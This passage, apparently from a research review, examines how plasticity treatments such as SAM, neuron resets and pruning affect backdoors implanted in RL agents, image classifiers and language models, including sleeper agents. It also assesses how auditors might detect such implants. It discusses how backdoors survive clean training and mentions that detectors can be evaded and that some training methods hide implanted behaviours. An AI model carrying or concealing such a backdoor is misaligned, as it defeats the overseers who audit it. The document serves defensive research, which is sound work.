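The researchers propose that clipping, resets, and shrink and perturb disrupt the connections that the backdoor uses. In one agent they examined closely, a few weights had grown much larger during backdoor training, which suggests that the backdoor relied on a few strong connections. Clipping weakens these connections and others that normal behaviour needs, so the agent has to rebuild both. Normal behaviour involves many more weights and is harder to rebuild, which would explain why clipping reduced normal performance more than it reduced the trigger rate.

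The researchers propose a second mechanism for spectral normalisation, layer normalisation and weight decay. In an untreated agent, the backdoor's gradient was nearly perpendicular to the gradients for ordinary situations. With spectral normalisation, the two pointed in almost the same direction. The researchers argue that the backdoor then shares more of its connections with normal behaviour, so fluctuations in RL training disturb it more.

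This is hard to reconcile with earlier evidence that similar gradients seemed to help a backdoor survive later training on clean data. Both findings could be true if these treatments make a backdoor harder to learn but longer-lasting once learned. The study cannot settle this because it did not test whether the backdoors survived later clean training.

The third mechanism explains the result for SAM. Ordinary training uses the gradient at the current weights. SAM first moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, and uses the gradient at that point instead. This gives more influence to directions in which the loss curves steeply. Suppose that triggered examples all push the weights in one direction, where the curvature is $\lambda$. Let $g$ be the gradient for the whole batch and $r$ the part of it perpendicular to the backdoor direction. The paper proves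 that, to a first approximation, SAM multiplies the influence of a triggered example in that direction by

$$1 + \frac{\rho\,\lambda\,\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}.$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, $\lambda = 50$, $\lVert g\rVert = 1$ and $\lVert r\rVert = 0.8$, the factor is 1.32, so each triggered example has 32% more influence. The proof assumes that the backdoor direction is also one of the principal directions of curvature, which is a strong simplification. Any rare pattern with the same geometry would get the same boost. The proof also assumes that the training data contains triggered examples, so it does not predict what SAM would do to a backdoor that is already implanted when training continues on clean data.

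### Lost plasticity might keep implants out

The study also suggests that lost plasticity could make an implant harder to add. Without treatment, the average trigger rate on the robots was 0.595 for backdoors learned during the original training and 0.178 for those learned afterwards. On the physics tasks, the rates were 0.608 and 0.234. The rate did not drop on the easier classic control tasks.

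In *UNIDOOR*, an earlier paper from the same group, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found that a single backdoor worked less reliably when they added it to a trained agent, and they attributed this to reduced plasticity. When they implanted several backdoors at once, the average trigger rate on six standard tasks was 0.84 for agents that learned them from the start and 0.69 for agents that had already been trained.

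*Angel or Demon* reports an additional experiment on two games with several agents. With one training algorithm, the trigger rates were 0.65 and 0.50 when agents learned the backdoor from the start, but 0.00 and 0.01 when they learned it after training. SAM raised the rates for late implanting to 0.17 and 0.21. With another algorithm, the gap between early and late implanting was much smaller.

If the trained agents resisted the backdoor because they had become less plastic, a developer who keeps an agent plastic may also make it easier for someone else to implant a behaviour. But neither paper measured how well the trained agents could learn an ordinary new task, so the agents may have resisted the backdoor only because it conflicted with what they had already learned.

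The main limitation of *Angel or Demon* is that it applied the treatments while the agents were learning the backdoor. It measured how well the backdoor worked at the end of that training, so it does not show what the treatments would do to a backdoor the agents had already learned. Ma and colleagues did try to remove finished backdoors on two of their tasks. Millions of steps of ordinary fine-tuning gradually lowered the trigger rate but did not eliminate the backdoor. Fine-tuning with a constantly changing learning rate badly damaged normal performance, which did not recover.

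### Treating a finished implant

SAM had the opposite effect when researchers applied it to finished implants. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) took image classifiers that had ten different backdoors and fine-tuned them on clean images equal to 5% of the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average trigger rate from 95.71% to 38.81%. Fine-tuning with SAM lowered it to 2.47%, with slightly better accuracy on clean images.

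They also examined why ordinary fine-tuning often failed to remove backdoors. One backdoor still had a trigger rate of 82.22% after 100 passes through the clean images. The network already classified these images well, so the gradients were tiny and the weights barely changed. A network in this state can seem to have lost plasticity when it just has little left to learn from the data.

SAM keeps the weights moving in this situation. For example, if the loss is $w^2/2$ and $w$ is 0.01, the ordinary gradient is 0.01. With $\rho = 0.1$, SAM computes the gradient at $w = 0.11$, so the update is eleven times as large. Zhu and colleagues used a version that also shifts large weights further, and in their networks the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor tended to have large weights.

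SAM strengthened backdoors in one study and removed them in the other, probably in large part because the RL agents kept seeing the trigger during training while the image classifiers saw only clean examples. The studies also used different networks, tasks and versions of SAM, which may have contributed. The success with image classifiers does not show that lost plasticity had protected the backdoors, because Zhu and colleagues did not test whether SAM made the networks better at learning new tasks. SAM may have removed the backdoors simply by moving the weights further.

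Two other removal methods resemble plasticity treatments. *PBP* (2024), which studies malware detectors, reports that fine-tuning on clean data often leads a model back to its backdoored behaviour. To prevent this, the method disturbs the weights before fine-tuning, much as shrink and perturb does. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) gives suspicious neurons new random weights, then retrains the network with a penalty for moving those neurons back towards their old weights. This is similar to ReDo, except that it selects neurons suspected of being linked to the backdoor rather than inactive ones.

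Methods that target the backdoor directly can succeed whether or not the network has lost plasticity. Averaging the network's weights with the base model's would be a more general treatment. It restored later learning in over-trained language models but has not been tested on implanted behaviours.

### Two kinds of dormant neuron

Resetting dormant neurons is harder to interpret than the other treatments, because a neuron that is inactive on ordinary inputs could be spare capacity or a trigger detector. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found both kinds in the same networks. They built backdoored networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, and recorded how active each neuron in one late layer was on clean inputs. They then removed the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.

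Removing neurons changed nothing at first, because the first ones removed responded neither to clean inputs nor to the trigger. The next ones responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so removing them sharply reduced the trigger's success rate while accuracy on clean inputs stayed about the same. Accuracy fell once neurons needed for normal recognition were removed. Stopping after accuracy had dropped by more than 4% reduced the trigger's success rate from 99% to 0 for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

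The trigger rate fell only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, so the implanted behaviour seems not to have needed most of the dormant neurons. But someone without the trigger could not have distinguished these from the dormant neurons it did need, because removing either kind left normal accuracy almost unchanged.

If ReDo removed a finished implant, it could therefore have done so by erasing the trigger detectors, without improving the network's ability to learn. Researchers could check this by measuring learning on a probe task before and after the reset. They could also reset the same number of neurons that respond to neither the trigger nor clean inputs. If this restored learning and later clean training removed the implant, lost plasticity would be a much more plausible reason for the implant's survival.

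Resets may have had little effect in the RL study because the agents kept training on triggered examples and could relearn any part of the backdoor that a reset erased. Resetting a network after the backdoor is fully implanted, then training it only on clean data, would prevent this.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also used dormancy to explain why fine-tuning on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor. Neurons that detect the trigger are silent on clean inputs, so they get no gradient from clean data. After fine-tuning alone, the trigger still worked 44% of the time in the speech network and 92% in the traffic-sign network. Pruning before fine-tuning reduced these rates to 2% and 29%. But fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor from the face network, which also had neurons that responded only to the trigger. Changes elsewhere in a network can evidently disable a backdoor even if its detectors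 get no gradient.

They suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning as a stronger defence. Enough noise would erase a backdoor, since it amounts to starting again from random weights. They left open how much noise is needed. Finding out would also show whether a treatment like shrink and perturb could remove an implant without destroying the network's useful abilities.

A dormant neuron can also change from one kind to the other. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) turns dormant neurons in AI agents into a backdoor, but does not establish whether pruning would remove the backdoor.

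### Implants that share neurons with normal behaviour

Pruning dormant neurons removes an implant only if the implant depends on them. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed that a backdoor can instead use the neurons that handle ordinary inputs. When they pruned a face-recognition network with such a backdoor, the trigger's success rate did not fall until accuracy had dropped below 23%.

Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, found a similar problem in spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. They tested two kinds of network on three datasets, removing the neurons least active on clean inputs until accuracy fell by about 4 points. In three of the six cases, the trigger rate did not change. In the other three, it fell by an average of 12 to 28 points, but results varied so much between runs that these falls may not be reliable.

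They attribute this to the triggered training examples keeping their correct labels, which would have let the network learn the trigger with neurons it already used to recognise that class, without needing dormant ones. This is plausible, but correct labels do not always make a backdoor resistant to pruning. Zhu and colleagues tried pruning followed by fine-tuning on two image backdoors of this type. One still had a trigger rate of 78.72%, while the other fell to 7.06%. On the first backdoor, fine-tuning alone worked much better, leaving a trigger rate of 10.76%.

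Riaño and colleagues tested pruning without the fine-tuning that normally follows it. They expected fine-tuning to restore accuracy rather than remove the backdoor, but the 2018 results give some reason to doubt this. Neurons that respond to ordinary inputs receive gradients from clean data, and fine-tuning lowered the trigger rate in all three of the 2018 networks whose backdoors shared neurons with normal behaviour. The rate fell from 100% to 0% for faces, from 78% to 52% for speech, and from 90% to 42% for traffic signs.

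In language models, the effect of pruning seems to depend on the implanted behaviour. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that removing whole components weakened a refusal-suppressing backdoor faster than it weakened general ability. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the model's answers was at least as widely distributed as general ability. Removing half of the components cut this backdoor's trigger rate from 46% to about 26%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 58% to about 44%.

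More selective pruning may work better. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) identifies the neurons responsible for the backdoor and reports that removing them neutralises the behaviour while keeping the model useful. A plasticity treatment that resets neurons for being inactive on ordinary text would miss any backdoor neurons that are also active on that text. An implant could therefore survive the reset because its neurons were missed, even if the network had fully regained its ability to learn.

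## Could lost plasticity reveal an implanted behaviour?

An auditor checking someone else's model usually doesn't know whether it contains an implant or what triggers it. Lost plasticity would be a convenient warning sign because the auditor could look for it without guessing the trigger. The most direct sign is slow learning on a probe task, but unusual sharpness, many dormant neurons and odd individual weights are easier to check for. A sign is useful only if implanted models show it and most clean models don't.

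### The probe test

The auditor needs the suspect's weights and a clean reference model. The base model is the obvious reference, but a clean model with similar fine-tuning would be better, since any fine-tuning can change how fast a model learns. The test would go like this:

1. Copy the suspect and the reference, and give each copy a fresh optimiser.
2. Train both copies on the same new task, with the same examples in the same order, and record the loss on held-out data at regular intervals.
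3. Calculate the area under each loss curve. A smaller area means that the loss fell sooner.
4. Repeat with other tasks, learning rates and random seeds, then discard the copies.

The Vietnamese probe of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues works in much the same way, with about 100 loss measurements per run. If the average areas for the suspect and the reference are $A_s$ and $A_r$, the slowdown in per cent is

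$$D = 100\left(\frac{A_s}{A_r} - 1\right).$$

Areas of 2.70 and 2.68, for example, give a slowdown of about 0.75%. The area also depends on where the curve starts, so a suspect that starts with some ability at the task can appear to learn quickly. Using several tasks makes this head start less likely to determine the result.

More comparisons also raise the chance of a false alarm. Three tasks at three learning rates give nine comparisons. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a clean model has a 37% chance of failing at least one. The auditor should therefore choose a single score in advance, such as the average slowdown across tasks with each model trained at its own best learning rate.

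The test takes a lot of compute. With three seeds, it requires 54 training runs. At 5 billion tokens per run, as in the Vietnamese probe, that comes to 270 billion tokens, about 1,500 times the number of output tokens used for the largest implant in the Llama replications.

### How many runs it takes

The number of runs needed depends on how large a slowdown the auditor wants to detect. The improvements of roughly 0.5% to 1.5% in the Vietnamese probe are a rough guide, since a model that lost the whole benefit would slow down by about as much. Those improvements took many billions of tokens, so a short implant might have a much smaller effect.

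Let $\delta$ be the slowdown and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed. For an 80% chance of detecting the slowdown at the 5% significance level, the number of runs of each model is roughly

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The counts below are slightly higher than the formula gives, because a small number of runs also leaves the noise itself uncertain.

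| Seed noise ($\sigma$) | Runs of each model to detect 0.5% | Runs of each model to detect 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 17 | 4 |
| 1% | 64 | 9 |

The top row may be realistic for language modelling. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a model with 50 million weights from scratch with five seeds, and the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027, about 0.1% of a typical area in the Vietnamese probe. Fine-tuning on a small dataset could be noisier.

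Accuracy scores are much less precise. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models on small language tasks with five seeds and found that accuracy had a standard deviation of up to about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.22). With that much noise, detecting a one-point drop would take about 286 runs of each model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing only the seed moved scores about twice as much as expected from the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark.

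The auditor can reduce seed noise with more runs, but differences between clean models are a harder problem. In the experiments of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, the language a small model had trained on before the probe changed the area by up to 2%. In the model with 27 million weights, learning was fastest after English and slowest after Japanese. This harmless difference in training data changed the area by more than the effects the auditor hopes to detect.

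The eight areas for that model have a standard deviation of about 0.63% of their mean. If clean models in general vary this much, following a bell curve, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 5% of them, the threshold would be a slowdown of about 1%. The auditor would then flag an implant that slowed learning by 0.5% about 20% of the time, and one that slowed it by 1.5% about 77% of the time. Extra runs would not improve these figures, because they measure the suspect more precisely but don't reduce the variation among clean models. A reference with a closely matching training history would help, but an auditor rarely has one. Eight values are also too few to estimate the spread precisely, and fine-tuned models may vary more or less than these did.

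### Which models would pass and fail

Lost plasticity probably wouldn't reveal a small implant. The standard recipe in *Backdoor4Good* used only 400 examples, and *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study from November 2026, shows that fewer than ten neurons can carry a backdoor. A change that small leaves almost every weight unchanged. On a new task without the trigger, the model should therefore have nearly the same gradients as a clean model and learn about as fast, so repeating the test probably wouldn't help.

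A clean model that has had too much fine-tuning would fail the test. The 32-pass model of Liu and colleagues, for instance, gained 38% less from RL than the 2-pass version, and an auditor who saw a similar gap on a probe task might blame a backdoor. Long pretraining can also make a model harder to adapt, but comparing the suspect with its base model largely removes that effect, because the two share their pretraining. They differ in their fine-tuning, so heavy ordinary fine-tuning is the main source of false alarms. A model with a safeguard such as SpecDef, which deliberately blocks retraining, would also fail badly.

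One published detector tests for the opposite effect. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) argue in *BackFlush* that a model that already has a backdoor learns another one more easily. They gave Llama-3.2-1B nine backdoors, then taught it and a clean copy one more. The backdoored model started with a clearly lower loss, and the gap was similar when they varied the number of earlier backdoors. But the clean model soon caught up, so this looks more like a head start than faster learning. The earlier training may have made this kind of output more likely, in which case clean training on similar outputs could produce the same gap. The test also needs a clean model for comparison, and they report no false-alarm rate.

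*Lie Detector* (2025) instead uses fine-tuning to test whether a behaviour is fragile. It first finds a candidate trigger, then fine-tunes the model on clean data and flags it if the trigger rate falls by more than 20 percentage points. An implant that survives clean training, as those in several of the Llama sleeper agents did, would not be flagged.

### Sharpness

Some evidence suggests that backdoors make networks sharper. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found a large difference in sharpness between backdoored and clean image classifiers, measured on their training data. *BackdoorBench* (2024) also found sharpness good at distinguishing between attacks and defences, but concluded that researchers still need to work out how to measure it accurately. *Angel or Demon* found that sharpness varied far more in backdoored RL agents, and suggests that developers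 watch for sudden changes during training. That requires access to the training run, which an outside auditor doesn't have. The paper also notes that normal sharpness differs between tasks, so no single threshold would work, and that researchers know too little about what else makes sharpness abnormal. Other known or suspected causes include a falling learning rate, over-training and rescaled weights.

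A newer measure avoids some of these problems. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) point out that averaging over a whole dataset can hide sharpness. A common approximation of sharpness is $\rho\,\lVert g\rVert$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\rho$ is the size of the weight change. If two training examples have gradients of 1 and −1, their average gradient is zero, so the measured sharpness is also zero, although each example alone gives a sharpness of $\rho$. Tan and colleagues therefore use small random batches, apply a short series of SAM updates, record the sharpness at each step, and measure how much it fluctuates.

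This measure flagged backdoored models that test accuracy and ordinary sharpness had missed. It also flagged overfitted models, as intended, because Tan and colleagues designed it to show whether a model will do well on new data. An auditor therefore can't tell from an alarm whether the cause is a backdoor or too much ordinary training. The auditor also needs the training data, or a cryptographic proof from a developer who has it. Tan and colleagues add that a backdoor acting only on inputs unlike the normal data need not affect how well the model generalises.

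### Dormant neurons and odd weights

Counting dormant neurons requires only the model's weights and some ordinary text, but the count is weak evidence of an implant. In the clean 53-million-weight model of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, nearly 2,700 of the 2,816 neurons in one layer were dormant for reasons unrelated to any trigger. An implant that used ten neurons could change the count by at most ten.

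Looking for individual neurons with unusual weights is more promising. The Microsoft team built a detector that does this without a clean reference model. They trained it on 151 models, some altered and some not, and tested it on 66 others. It flagged 32 of the 35 altered models (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%), so clean models evidently have unusual neurons too. Each of the detector's five measures, used alone, flagged between 10% and 45% of the clean models.

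The team made all the altered models from three base models, using the same family of edits. The detector may therefore miss other kinds of implants, particularly those that ordinary training spreads across many weights. It also detects an unusual pattern in the weights whether or not that pattern affects learning, so it does not measure plasticity.

### When most models are clean

When altered models are rare, a false-alarm rate of 9.7% means that most alarms would be wrong. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, of which 100 are altered. The detector would flag about 91 of the altered models and about 960 of the 9,900 clean ones, so fewer than 9% of its alarms would be right. This estimate is rough because the false-alarm rate comes from just three false alarms among 31 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 26%. At 2%, nearly a third of the alarms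 would be right, and at 26%, only about 3% would be.

The Microsoft team also asked two AI models to audit each model directly, with up to two hours per audit. These audits missed more altered models but rarely accused a clean one. The last three columns apply the measured rates to the same 10,000 models:

| Method | Altered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
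|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | 91 | 960 | 9% |
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 73 | 96 | 43% |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 56 | 192 | 23% |

Astra's false-alarm rate was low because it returned no verdict on the other 102 of the 103 clean models. It could still be useful as a second step. If the detector and Astra made independent mistakes, using Astra to audit only the roughly 1,050 models the detector flagged would leave about 67 correct alarms and 9 false ones. Their mistakes are probably not independent, since both examine the same weights, so the real result would be worse.

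The probe test would do badly in this setting. With the thresholds calculated earlier, it would catch 20 altered models and raise about 495 false alarms if implants slowed learning by 0.5%, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct. It would also require several training runs for every model.

### Detectors that do not rely on plasticity

Other current methods find implants by examining the changes that fine-tuning made or the model's internal activity, and some also show what the implant does. A plasticity test would have to improve on these methods to be worth running.

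*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovers part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and scores how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These scores are almost useless on their own, because ordinary fine-tuning favours many of the same tokens. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tuned models. With this comparison, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested.

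Ordinary differences in training also caused false alarms in this study. When the suspects were trained with a different recipe from the clean comparison models, the method flagged two of six clean suspects. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed these false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor. However, the tests used small models and an artificial task.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, instead look for words that describe the hidden behaviour. They translate the main directions of the weight change into ranked lists of tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, all based on a model with 4 billion weights, their best method ranked a word that named the behaviour in the top ten. This measures how informative the lists are, but an auditor who doesn't already know the word still has to interpret them.

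They also trained a clean control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls revealed that two apparent detections were false, because they showed the same signs. For example, one method ranked the trigger just as highly in a control, so it had detected that the model had learned to read the trigger, not that the trigger had any effect. Both this paper and Khilar's report that someone who knows how a detector works can evade it.

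Several other methods have done well in narrower tests:

- *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) separated clean from poisoned LoRA additions perfectly on held-out benchmarks for three model families. Khilar notes that detectors of this type need many labelled examples, and that one fell from perfect separation in models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 in models with 7 billion, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.
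- A method that runs the suspect and examines its attention detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms, according to Khilar.
- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its method to a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent. The top-ranked prompts closely resembled the trigger, although none of them set off the behaviour.
- MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simple linear test on a sleeper agent's activations can recognise triggered inputs, even if the examples used to build the test contain neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes this to the large difference between activations with and without the trigger. The test can stop a triggered request as it arrives, but it doesn't tell an auditor in advance what the trigger is.

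Weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets and much less well on large, complex ones, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), as quoted by Khilar. The report comes from a large research programme on backdoor detection.

Most of these results also come from implants that researchers made themselves, which may be unusually easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method strongly affected how well four interpretability techniques could identify a behaviour, even when the model organisms showed it about equally often. Mixing the behaviour into a model's normal post-training often made it harder to identify than adding it afterwards. Teaching the behaviour to a second model by training it on the first model's answers usually hid it much more.
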